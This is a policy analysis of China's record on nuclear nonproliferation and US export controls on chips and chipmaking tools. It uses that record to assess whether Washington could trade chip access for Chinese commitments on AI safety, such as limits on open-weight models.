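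China's immediate motive for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was to escape the isolation that followed the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would leave China the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. In August, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, China announced that it would join too. Japan supplied about 70 percent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it after 1989. China formally joined in March 1992.

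Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not settle what the treaty required of China. China agreed to sell reactors to Iran, which was also a member and accepted inspections. American officials wanted all such sales to stop because they thought Iran would use civilian projects to prepare for a bomb. China dropped the sale of one small reactor in 1992, shortly before a close vote in Congress on its trade status, and suspended the sale of two larger ones in 1995. It continued with other projects in Iran, since the NPT allowed them.

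### From ring magnets to export laws

In early 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese state company had sold 5,000 ring magnets to Pakistan's laboratory at Kahuta. The magnets were made for the bearings of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. They were not on any international control list, and Chinese diplomats privately said they had not known about the sale.

A 1994 US law required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully" helped another state's nuclear weapons programme. The harshest penalty would have cancelled $10 billion in loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. For three months the State Department held up new export loans as if sanctions were already in force. The talks took place during and after a military crisis in which China fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.

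On 11 May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that were outside international inspection. The public statement didn't mention magnets, but American officials said China had privately confirmed that the promise covered them. Washington decided against sanctions because it had no evidence that China's leaders had approved the magnet sale. This let Beijing settle the dispute without admitting fault, but it also showed that the government could not keep its promises if it didn't know what its companies were selling.

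China spent the next two years building a system of controls, and the old reactor agreement helped speed the work. The Clinton administration said it would activate the agreement if China stopped helping Pakistan's weapons programme and uninspected plants, joined an international export-control group, wrote effective export laws, and cut back its nuclear work with Iran.

- In September 1997 China published a nuclear export law with licences, penalties for violators, and a control list identical to the NSG's.
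- In October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that agrees which nuclear exports should require IAEA inspections.
- At a summit in Washington that month, it promised in writing to begin no new nuclear projects with Iran and to cancel the most worrying existing ones.
- In June 1998 it added a law on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

The cooperation agreement finally took effect in March 1998, but Chinese companies had still bought no American reactors by the time Medeiros was writing. They already had French, Canadian and Russian ones, and China was scaling back its nuclear plans. Medeiros concludes that President Jiang Zemin mainly wanted a successful state visit, the first by a Chinese leader since 1985, and a better relationship with Washington. If so, the agreement was valuable mainly as a sign of respect.

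The new controls were soon tested, in January 1998, when American intelligence detected talks between a Chinese company and an Iranian nuclear centre over hundreds of tonnes of a chemical used to process uranium. Washington told Beijing, which investigated and stopped the sale. This was closer to joint enforcement than anything the two governments had done before, although it depended on American spying on a Chinese company.

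China issued its missile export law in August 2002 and new rules on biological and chemical goods soon afterwards. When it joined the NSG in 2004, the group's main control list had been part of Chinese law for almost seven years, so membership required less change than it might seem.

### Pressure, reward, reputation or security?

In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros call the change of the 1990s "remarkable" because China signed three major treaties it had attacked for years. It is harder to separate the causes of the change, but comparing nuclear and missile exports helps, because the same US administrations used sanctions and rewards on both over roughly the same period.

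China moved from private promises to published laws on nuclear exports. It also made repeated concessions on missile exports, but each promise was narrow and a new dispute usually followed. Medeiros attributes much of the difference to Chinese officials' beliefs. By the mid-1990s, many thought the spread of nuclear weapons threatened China, but few thought the same about missiles, which officials regarded as ordinary weapons. Some also argued that if Washington could arm Taiwan, China could arm Pakistan.

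The comparison is imperfect because missile sales would have been harder to stop, even for a government that wanted to. China's nuclear industry was small and centralised, while its missile industry was large and scattered, and its firms wanted export income. But the difference in beliefs also fits China's earlier conduct, since it had become wary of spreading nuclear weapons in the 1960s, long before Washington offered it anything.

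American pressure worked best on a single sale or a gap in an existing promise, as with the ring magnets, and worked badly when the Americans were wrong. In 1993 they insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and US forces tracked it at sea. Inspectors eventually found none, and the US government did not apologise. The episode convinced many people in China that nonproliferation was an excuse to bully their country, and some officials who had been willing to believe American intelligence stopped trusting it.

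Rewards worked best when Chinese leaders wanted something for larger reasons, such as electricity in 1984 or a successful summit in 1997. The drawback was that China made so many promises in return for better relations that its officials came to see some of them as conditional on good relations. This was especially true of promises about missiles, where a sale of American fighters to Taiwan could undo months of diplomacy.

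China probably joined the nuclear regime for reasons of security and reputation, while American pressure and rewards explain much of how strictly it came to apply the rules. Medeiros gives Washington more credit overall, but he too says that China's decision to join the NPT had little to do with specific US policies. He also doubts that China would have accepted such strict limits on Pakistan and Iran if the Americans had not kept asking.

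### Membership under an embargo

China was still under the American arms embargo of 1989 when it joined the NSG. Since 1999 the United States had also treated commercial satellites as military goods, which in practice ended their launch on Chinese rockets. The embargo did not stop China from joining the NSG, just as an embargo had not stopped the Soviet Union from helping to found it.

But Washington was easing its restrictions on civilian nuclear trade while China adopted the nuclear rules, and the embargo covered other goods. China's cooperation was weakest on missiles, where American restrictions on satellites and rocket technology affected the same companies whose exports the MTCR was meant to limit. Other causes also contributed, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, chip controls are more like the missile case, because they restrict the same goods that an AI regime would ask China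 to help control.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004, the year it entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The MTCR admits new members only by consensus, and it did not admit China. American officials were still concerned about Chinese companies' missile-related exports. China has said it follows the regime's limits, but it has had no vote on them.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan remained a problem after it joined the NSG in 2004. The group's rules bar most reactor sales to countries that, like Pakistan, do not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. In 2010 China confirmed plans to build two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, where it had already supplied others. Beijing said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them, while American officials said that China had not declared these reactors when it joined. China built them anyway,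 under IAEA inspection. The United States had weakened its own position in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India from the same rule. The NSG also works by consensus, so it could not formally censure China without China's consent.

*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a report for the US Congress, lists Pakistan, North Korea and Iran as recipients of Chinese technology and still treats China's role in proliferation as a security problem. This gives some support to McGuire's low opinion of China's compliance, but the record is uneven. China largely kept promises that it had written into law and that fitted its view of its own security, and it was least reliable where Pakistan was involved.

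### How much carries over to AI?

China joined the NSG two decades after it joined the IAEA. An AI regime could not wait that long, because dangerous abilities now reach open-weight models in months. Some of the delay would not recur, because China now has experienced negotiators and a working licensing system. In the early 1980s, it had hardly any officials who understood nonproliferation and no export-control law. Agreement on what is dangerous mattered most in the nuclear case, and it may take longer to develop than expertise or a licensing system.

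The nuclear rules also existed before China accepted them. The NPT's growing membership made staying out embarrassing, and in 1997 Chinese officials could copy the NSG's list into national law. AI has no agreed list of dangerous models and no treaty that most countries have joined. China would lose little prestige by refusing to join a regime that was mainly an American proposal.

China joined the NSG almost three decades after its founding. It had to obey and apply the group's rules, but it had not been a co-guarantor from the start, as some AI proposals would require it to be. The closest it came to that role in these years was in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. China hosted a meeting of foreign ministers in Geneva, and Chinese and American diplomats jointly drafted a UN Security Council resolution that told both countries to stop testing and give up their nuclear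 programmes. India and Pakistan kept their weapons, and by 1999 the US and China had begun to back away from many of the resolution's demands.

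## Can the United States sell China finished chips and still withhold chipmaking tools?

The United States has tried this since January 2026, when it began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while it and its allies withheld the best chipmaking tools. The policy is workable, but selling chips without the tools would be a weak concession in a deal on AI, because China has let in only a small part of what Washington approved. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy chips made in China.

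### Why a tool is worth more than a chip

The buyer of a chip gets a fixed amount of computing power, and it loses value as AI models grow. If frontier training keeps needing 4.2 times as much computing power each year, the growth rate McGuire gives, a cluster just big enough to train a frontier model today will have this fraction of the power needed in three years:

1 ÷ 4.2³ ≈ 1/74, or a little over 1 percent

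The owner could still use the old chips to run smaller models, but would have to buy many more to stay at the frontier.

A lithography machine can work for decades, and its owner gets better at using it. When a plant starts making a new chip, many chips on each wafer are faulty. Engineers find the causes by processing thousands of wafers and adjusting the machines. If they raise the share of working chips from 30 to 60 percent, the plant makes twice as many working chips with the same equipment.

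Huawei's production gives a sense of the difference. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong match about eight months of its output in processing performance. If new tools let Huawei double its output, China would gain that much extra computing power every eight months. (Huawei would also need twice as much memory, which takes tools of its own to make.)

### Which tools China cannot buy

The most important missing tool is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly:

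k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k depends on the factory's process. With k at 0.3, a realistic value, the two main types of machine compare as follows:

- Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which shines light through a film of water: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

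A factory without EUV can still make finer features by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. The extra passes raise costs and the chance of error. They also require more deposition, which adds thin films of material to the wafer, and more etching, which cuts patterns into those films. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, was making 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone by September 2023, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Older lithography machines are therefore valuable to China, as are the deposition and etching machines used alongside them.

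The United States cannot control these tools alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes the leading lithography machines and Japanese companies make many of the others. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes how each government restricts the tools.

| Item | Restrictions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | The Netherlands bars exports to China |
| Immersion DUV lithography | The Netherlands requires licences for the more advanced machines, but ASML still sells others |
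| Deposition and etching machines | The United States restricts those for advanced processors and memory, and Japan has controlled many since July 2023 |
| Parts and servicing | American companies face strict limits at advanced Chinese plants, while allied companies have more freedom |

Japan's controls cover 23 categories of equipment, including machines for cleaning and inspecting wafers. But servicing is a large gap in the export controls. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 note from the US research firm Rhodium Group, reported that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still service machines that SMIC used to make advanced chips. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could reduce China's output even if every machine stayed in China.

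Members of Congress want to close these gaps with the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. It would ban selling any immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there. It would also cut off foreign tools and technical support to every plant run by five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, according to the office of Senator Ricketts, a sponsor (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The original text also banned sales of some advanced etching machines, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban. The Next Web expects the bill to affect every advanced or nearly advanced chip plant in China.

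The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would apply American law to their companies' equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in making that argument because it earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, but Dassen may still be right.

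### From the H20 to the H200

US policy on finished chips has changed much more often than policy on tools. Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the tightened chip controls. It had far less processing power than Nvidia's best chips, but its good memory suited it to inference, or running a trained model for users. Brookings reports that Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of H20s to China and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from them in 2024.

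On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent and told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that this was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange.

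The Chinese government then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. If Lutnick's account is right, Washington had allowed sales of a chip that Beijing didn't want its companies to have in exchange for the magnets.

In December 2025 President Trump offered a much better chip, the H200. The case-by-case review that began in January 2026 is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

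The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and Nvidia has to ship them through the United States on their way to China so that the tariff can be collected, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The detour is probably there because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington has still refused to license Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, including the B30A, a cut-down version designed for the Chinese market. On 20 November 2026, Bessent credited Trump with a "very firm line" on Blackwell, according to AsiaOne.

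Congress may soon make that limit harder to change. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that one of the three would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the president would need Congress's approval to offer China the B30A before mid-2028.

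### How many H200s has China bought?

The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but none of them had bought any H200s by mid-May 2026. Trump said this was "because they chose not to", but the choice was more accurately the Chinese government's.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in the summer. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

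US licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but the companies had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. If all ten companies had the same allowance, Washington had licensed up to a million chips, of which Beijing was prepared to admit less than a fifth.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were slow. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

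The best sales figure comes from Nvidia, which sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000 to $40,000, that would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips, with combined computing power equal to 7 to 9 percent of Huawei's expected output for the year. If the US government charged its tariff on the full sale price, it collected about $600 million.

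The $2.4 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it comes to $4,000 per chip, which is far too little. Nvidia may not have counted chips that buyers had yet to accept, or the Reuters estimate of the stockpile, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Three days later, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

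But Chinese companies do want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. The small number of H200 orders therefore reflects Beijing's policy much more than the companies' needs.

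### The case for keeping China dependent

Supporters argue that selling chips to China slows the country's own chip industry. Lutnick said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

The argument depends partly on software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with a system called CUDA, which is much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent. As long as Chinese engineers keep writing for CUDA, they have little reason to find and fix the problems in Huawei's software. Huawei also loses sales that would help fund its research, and Washington can still cut off the supply of Nvidia chips.

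Rhodium Group calls this policy a "sliding scale", under which Washington lets Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia can always offer something slightly more attractive. Under Biden, Washington froze the performance limit so that China would fall further behind as American chips improved.

This policy depends on the tool controls. If SMIC could buy EUV machines, Huawei could make more and better chips, and Nvidia would lose its advantage. Rhodium Group points out that Nvidia has reason to want the tool controls kept, since it competes with Huawei. Selling chips while withholding tools is therefore coherent, at least as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

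But the tool controls also weaken the argument for chip sales. Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it wouldn't lose many sales to a competitor. In the short run, H200 sales would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. They might still slow Huawei by lowering its prices and keeping developers on CUDA, but those effects are smaller than supporters of the sales suggest.

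### Faster Chinese AI now

The most direct objection is that chips sold to China help Chinese AI immediately, whatever their later effect on Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Admitting all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would add roughly 30 percent to that.

Even chips too weak to train the best models can help China deploy AI. Rhodium Group argues that the H20 would have eased China's shortage of computing power for inference, which the government needs for its plan to spread AI throughout manufacturing and logistics.

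The weight of this objection depends on what the chips are for. If Washington's aim is to keep its lead, giving China 30 percent more computing power works against that aim. If China had joined a regime with inspections and limits on training, the same chips would be less dangerous, because inspectors could check how companies used them. Smugglers already bring these chips into China, but chips sold under the regime would have a known owner and location.

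### Why Beijing declines

Keeping China dependent on American chips works as a strategy only if China accepts it, and Beijing has seen what Washington is trying to do. Brookings gives several reasons for Beijing's refusal. The most convincing is that Washington banned the H20 after Chinese companies had bought it and DeepSeek had tuned its models to run on it. Chinese officials have good reason to expect the same with the H200.

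Brookings also compares chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market, although their networks were better than China's own UnionPay. China lost a case over this at the World Trade Organization in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process a domestic payment there until 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. Chinese officials may think it is worth accepting a few years of weaker AI models to build a strong chip industry. Catching up in chips is harder than in card networks, though, because it requires machines that only a Dutch company can make.

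Huawei is developing a design it calls LogicFolding, which stacks circuits so that SMIC can improve its chips without EUV. Huawei says chips using this design will match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. If they do, the tool controls will limit China's chipmaking much less.

The sliding scale may even encourage Beijing to support Huawei. Rhodium Group observes that if Washington allows China to buy better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei improves, money spent on Huawei brings China both better Chinese chips and permission to buy better American ones.

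Brookings concluded in June that American companies had no prospect of regaining their old position in China and that their share of its AI chip market was zero. The market share figure is out of date, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips there a few months later. But those sales support the broader argument, because Beijing allowed American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference for Chinese suppliers. That gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve, which is close to the opposite of what Lutnick wanted.

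### Could finished chips be a partial concession?

Offering China more H200s would gain the United States very little in negotiations on AI, because China has not used the permission it already has to buy them. Blackwell chips would be more tempting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with these chips, over three times as much as for an H200 server. But Beijing might still ration them for the same reasons, and Congress may block their sale.

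Chips do have one advantage as a concession, because Washington could release them in stages and stop if China broke its promises. But the easier it is for Washington to stop sales, the less Beijing can rely on them. Chinese officials have already seen from the H20 and H200 how quickly American policy can change.

Selling chips would also leave China's main grievance in place, because the tool controls hold back its development for longer than any limit on the H200. The MATCH Act would force American rules on Dutch and Japanese companies, adding to Beijing's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. When members of Congress moved in July to add export-control measures to the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

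Washington could make an offer on tools without including EUV, by promising not to tighten the present controls, so that Chinese plants could keep buying older lithography machines and having them serviced. That would probably matter more to Beijing than another 100,000 H200s, and the Dutch government would welcome it. Washington set a limited precedent in 2025, when it restricted chip-design software during the trade war and then withdrew the restrictions. Rhodium Group classes those restrictions as something the United States was willing to bargain with, unlike the controls on chipmaking machines, which it calls "foundational".

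Selling China finished chips would not make it a stronger co-guarantor, even if the sales kept China dependent on the United States as intended. China would have more computing power but less ability to replace it, and the United States could cut off the supply at any time. Finished chips could help persuade Beijing to accept a modest agreement, such as sharing methods for testing models. For the larger task of enforcing limits on other countries, Beijing would want a secure chip supply of its own, as the Soviet Union had in nuclear technology, and the controls on chipmaking tools exist to prevent that.

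## Who would trade chip access for Chinese commitments, and who objects?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider trading the chip controls for Chinese help with AI nonproliferation. Under his 2026 proposal, the United States would loosen or remove the controls if a deal required it, and China would stop its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Several American specialists who support AI talks with China reject such a trade, and Congress is close to preventing negotiators from offering the most valuable chips. But most alternatives would do little to restrict anyone outside the two countries.

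### Why Mallaby changed his mind

In January 2023 Mallaby wrote a Washington Post essay supporting the controls, which he thought could keep frontier AI out of China and give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he was arguing in The New York Times that the controls had failed. He explained the change in a May interview with The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

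Mallaby argued against the export controls in a podcast debate with Chris McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. One of his three arguments was that the controls had slowed China without stopping it, since Chinese models were only months behind.

He also thought a short lead was worth less than supporters had assumed. The head of a major AI company had told him that slowing China for three or four years would be enough, because by then AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby now finds that too simple. A law firm, for example, has to win its clients' consent and secure their data before it can use a new model, so a country a few months behind could make up the time by putting AI to work faster.

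His last argument was that the controls had lost Washington a possible partner. In 2022, he said, it could have made the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states its main worry and recruited China to help prevent it, but it chose to treat China as the threat. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it far riskier than a large American lead.

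The Soviet precedent suggests that Washington didn't face such a stark choice, although Mallaby's point has some merit because China depends more on foreign technology than the Soviet Union did.

A book tour of four Chinese cities strengthened his doubts. Former Biden officials had led him to expect little interest in AI safety, yet people kept raising it unprompted. He had only about 30 conversations over eight days, many with people who had come to hear about a book on AI. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. The trip is decent evidence that some influential Chinese people worry about AI, but it shows very little about what their government would accept.

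### What each side would do

Mallaby would start talks with the controls in place and offer to loosen or remove them as a "sweetener" if China needed one. In the interview with The Wire China, he didn't specify which controls he meant, though he listed chips, chipmaking tools and technical advice from Americans among the things Washington denies China. A deal on H200s, which Beijing is already rationing, would be very different from a deal on lithography machines.

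He was clearer about the commitments, which would apply to both countries:

- Each government would review powerful models before release and control how companies released them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
- Neither would allow open weights for such models.
- Each would try to prevent "spillovers". Mallaby worries that Beijing might restrict a model like Anthropic's Mythos at home but let Chinese companies export an open-weight version, because it would destabilise Western networks.

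Open weights matter so much to him because users can strip out a downloaded model's safeguards and the developer can't cut them off. By contrast, when hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI shut off their access.

Mallaby thinks deterrence can handle the rivalry between the United States and China, as it did in the Cold War, while a separate regime keeps AI from criminals and terrorists. His model for other countries is the NPT, which let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they didn't build a bomb. In the podcast, he proposed supplying AI to any country that wanted it if it gave up dangerous open models. He argued that other countries would have to agree because only the United States and perhaps China can produce the whole chain of technology that AI needs.

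This is convincing for future frontier models, which need huge numbers of chips, but less so for models that anyone can already download. No US-China agreement could take back the copies of Qwen that other governments have already built on. Some governments might also dislike relying on AI services that a foreign power could switch off, as the United States did in June 2026.

The NPT is not a precedent for the chip concession, because its civilian benefits went to states without nuclear weapons. China would be in the position of the Soviet Union, which helped write the treaty and got no relief from COCOM export controls in return. The reactor agreement that Washington offered China from the 1980s is a closer match, and it won some Chinese commitments but not others.

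Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who debated Mallaby, doubts that the nuclear comparison works. A bomb looks nothing like a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty banned. Nuclear exporters had a milder version of this problem with unlisted goods such as ring magnets. The two governments could define a dangerous model by its test results, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their virologist standard, but they would first have to agree on the tests and then keep updating them.

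Washington might also fail to deliver its side of a deal. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan praised the "geostrategic value" of open models, as a Brookings essay by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander notes. McGuire agrees with Mallaby that powerful open models are dangerous but warns that American limits on them could raise constitutional free-speech questions.

### What Chinese negotiators have asked for

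Chinese officials and advisers have been much more specific about what they want than about what they would give. They came closest to making an offer in Geneva in 2024. *MAD problem*, an article that cites people familiar with the talks, reports that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls, which would mean that Beijing was offering only discussion in return. The refusal was probably less absolute than the article suggests, because both governments' summaries described an exchange of views, and by September 2026 China was willing to talk without discussing the controls.

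Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, heard a similar list in Beijing in 2026. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), he writes that Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists all complained about export controls, then limits on remote access, then the Entity List, before asking to shift the discussion from competition to "managed risk". He doesn't mention any commitment they offered in exchange.

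Some Chinese academics don't seem to expect an early deal on chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found the May summit significant because it helped the two sides develop a shared understanding of "bottom lines", not because it resolved their differences.

Trading chip access may gain Washington less than Mallaby assumes, because China may close its most capable models anyway. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that the company wasn't sure how much longer it could keep its models open. MacCarthy (2026) reported in July, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the change had not yet reached the leading Chinese open model.

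### Should Washington pay for safety?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should reject any chips-for-safety trade, as it did in 2024. He doesn't argue the point at length, but his essay suggests a reason. By 2026 Chinese researchers were running their own tests for extreme risks, so both countries had an interest in managing those risks whatever happened to the controls. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

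His Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan gives a fuller argument in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and keeps the other informed. He says a government that acts only to get chips won't have the sustained desire to solve hard and changing problems that making AI safe requires. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

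Beall would combine tighter export controls with what he calls a competition floor, under which the two countries would cooperate on two dangers, the weaponisation of AI and systems that escape control, and compete without restraint on everything else. He wanted the May summit to produce a single sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side with the authority to follow it up. The arrangement would rest on both countries' fear of these dangers and would not require trust or concessions.

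Self-interest gives China a good reason to test its models and stop them from escaping their developers' control, but a weaker reason to keep weights private. A Chinese company that publishes a powerful model gains users worldwide, while much of the harm from its misuse may fall on other countries, which is the kind of spillover that worries Mallaby. When China bears the burden of restraint and many of the benefits go elsewhere, it makes sense to offer China something in return.

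Sheehan's objection also applies to some commitments more than others. No one can get sincere research into how to control AI by trading chip access for it. But if a government stops a company from publishing model weights, the weights stay private whether or not the government believes in the policy. China's record fits this distinction fairly well, since it kept to its nuclear export laws better than to its vaguer promises on missiles.

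A trade could still encourage Beijing to demand something in return for every safety measure. According to *MAD problem*, American diplomats complain that China uses dialogue for political gain, for example by ending climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Washington could reduce this risk by keeping discussions of accidents and testing separate from the trade, and by offering chips only for limits that China wouldn't adopt on its own.

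### Can exchanging practices bind other countries?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the new AI dialogue to exclude all bargaining. In their Brookings essay, they propose regular meetings where technical experts from both governments would compare how they test models for cyber, weapons and reliability risks and how they reduce them. The agenda would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose aiming for a treaty "or even shared norms", although they accept that red lines might come up once the two sides trusted each other more.

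They reject even Paul Triolo's more limited proposal that the two governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and non-state actors' use of AI. They prefer the example of the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president announced something he already thought was right.

This caution is practical, because MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure on open models as a way of holding back its AI industry. A dialogue that began by attacking open models might end before it produced anything.

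But an exchange of practices cannot by itself restrict a third country. In the podcast, McGuire gives the example of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed them and quietly cooperated with Moscow on the technology. That made both arsenals safer without any trade, but it didn't stop any other country from building a bomb. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the superpowers needed the NPT and the suppliers' agreement on what not to sell.

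MacCarthy's July article suggests a way to move from exchanges to binding rules. A neutral body would set standards for cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of human control, and approved auditors would test models against them and certify those that passed. American law would then require cloud companies and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to refuse foreign open models without a certificate.

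A developer in France or India would have to meet these standards to reach users through American sites, even if its government has signed nothing. The scheme is also a kind of trade, since Chinese models that passed would keep their access to American customers, and Washington would not have to give up any chips. That access could be worth a lot to Chinese companies because US officials are considering banning their models.

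The weak point of MacCarthy's proposal is that a developer could publish the same weights on a site outside the United States. China would have to close that gap by imposing matching rules on its own hosting sites and developers, but MacCarthy says only that Beijing "might be encouraged" to copy the American system or use it. His proposal therefore depends on a Chinese decision that technical talks could make easier but not guarantee.

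A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), proposes working through international standards bodies, where American and Chinese engineers already meet. It compares this with aviation, where technicians agreed on how to measure things before governments agreed on what to do about them. Technical standards could give a regime the definitions that Goldsmith thinks it lacks. But aviation standards bind countries because governments signed a treaty in 1944 that commits them to apply the standards or declare where their own practices differ.

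Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough, and he contrasts it with more ambitious ideas such as an AI nonproliferation treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander want any wider forum that grows out of the talks to remain "rigidly non-regulatory". Exchanges of practice are therefore a sensible way to begin, and the two governments could learn from them what a dangerous model looks like. But a regime that binds others would also need both governments to agree to withhold something, and so far Beijing has little reason to do so.

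The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, would go further than exchanging practices. Before the September 2026 dialogue, it urged the two countries to start discussing how to moderate the speed of frontier development, while accepting that no treaty would follow soon. Each country would agree to restraint in exchange for the other's, which might interest Beijing more than chips because American companies would be restrained too. A US president who wants to preserve the American lead would dislike the idea.

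### Are chips the right thing to offer?

A Chatham House essay criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It doesn't assess trading chip access for safety commitments, but if chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, Washington would be offering something of declining value.

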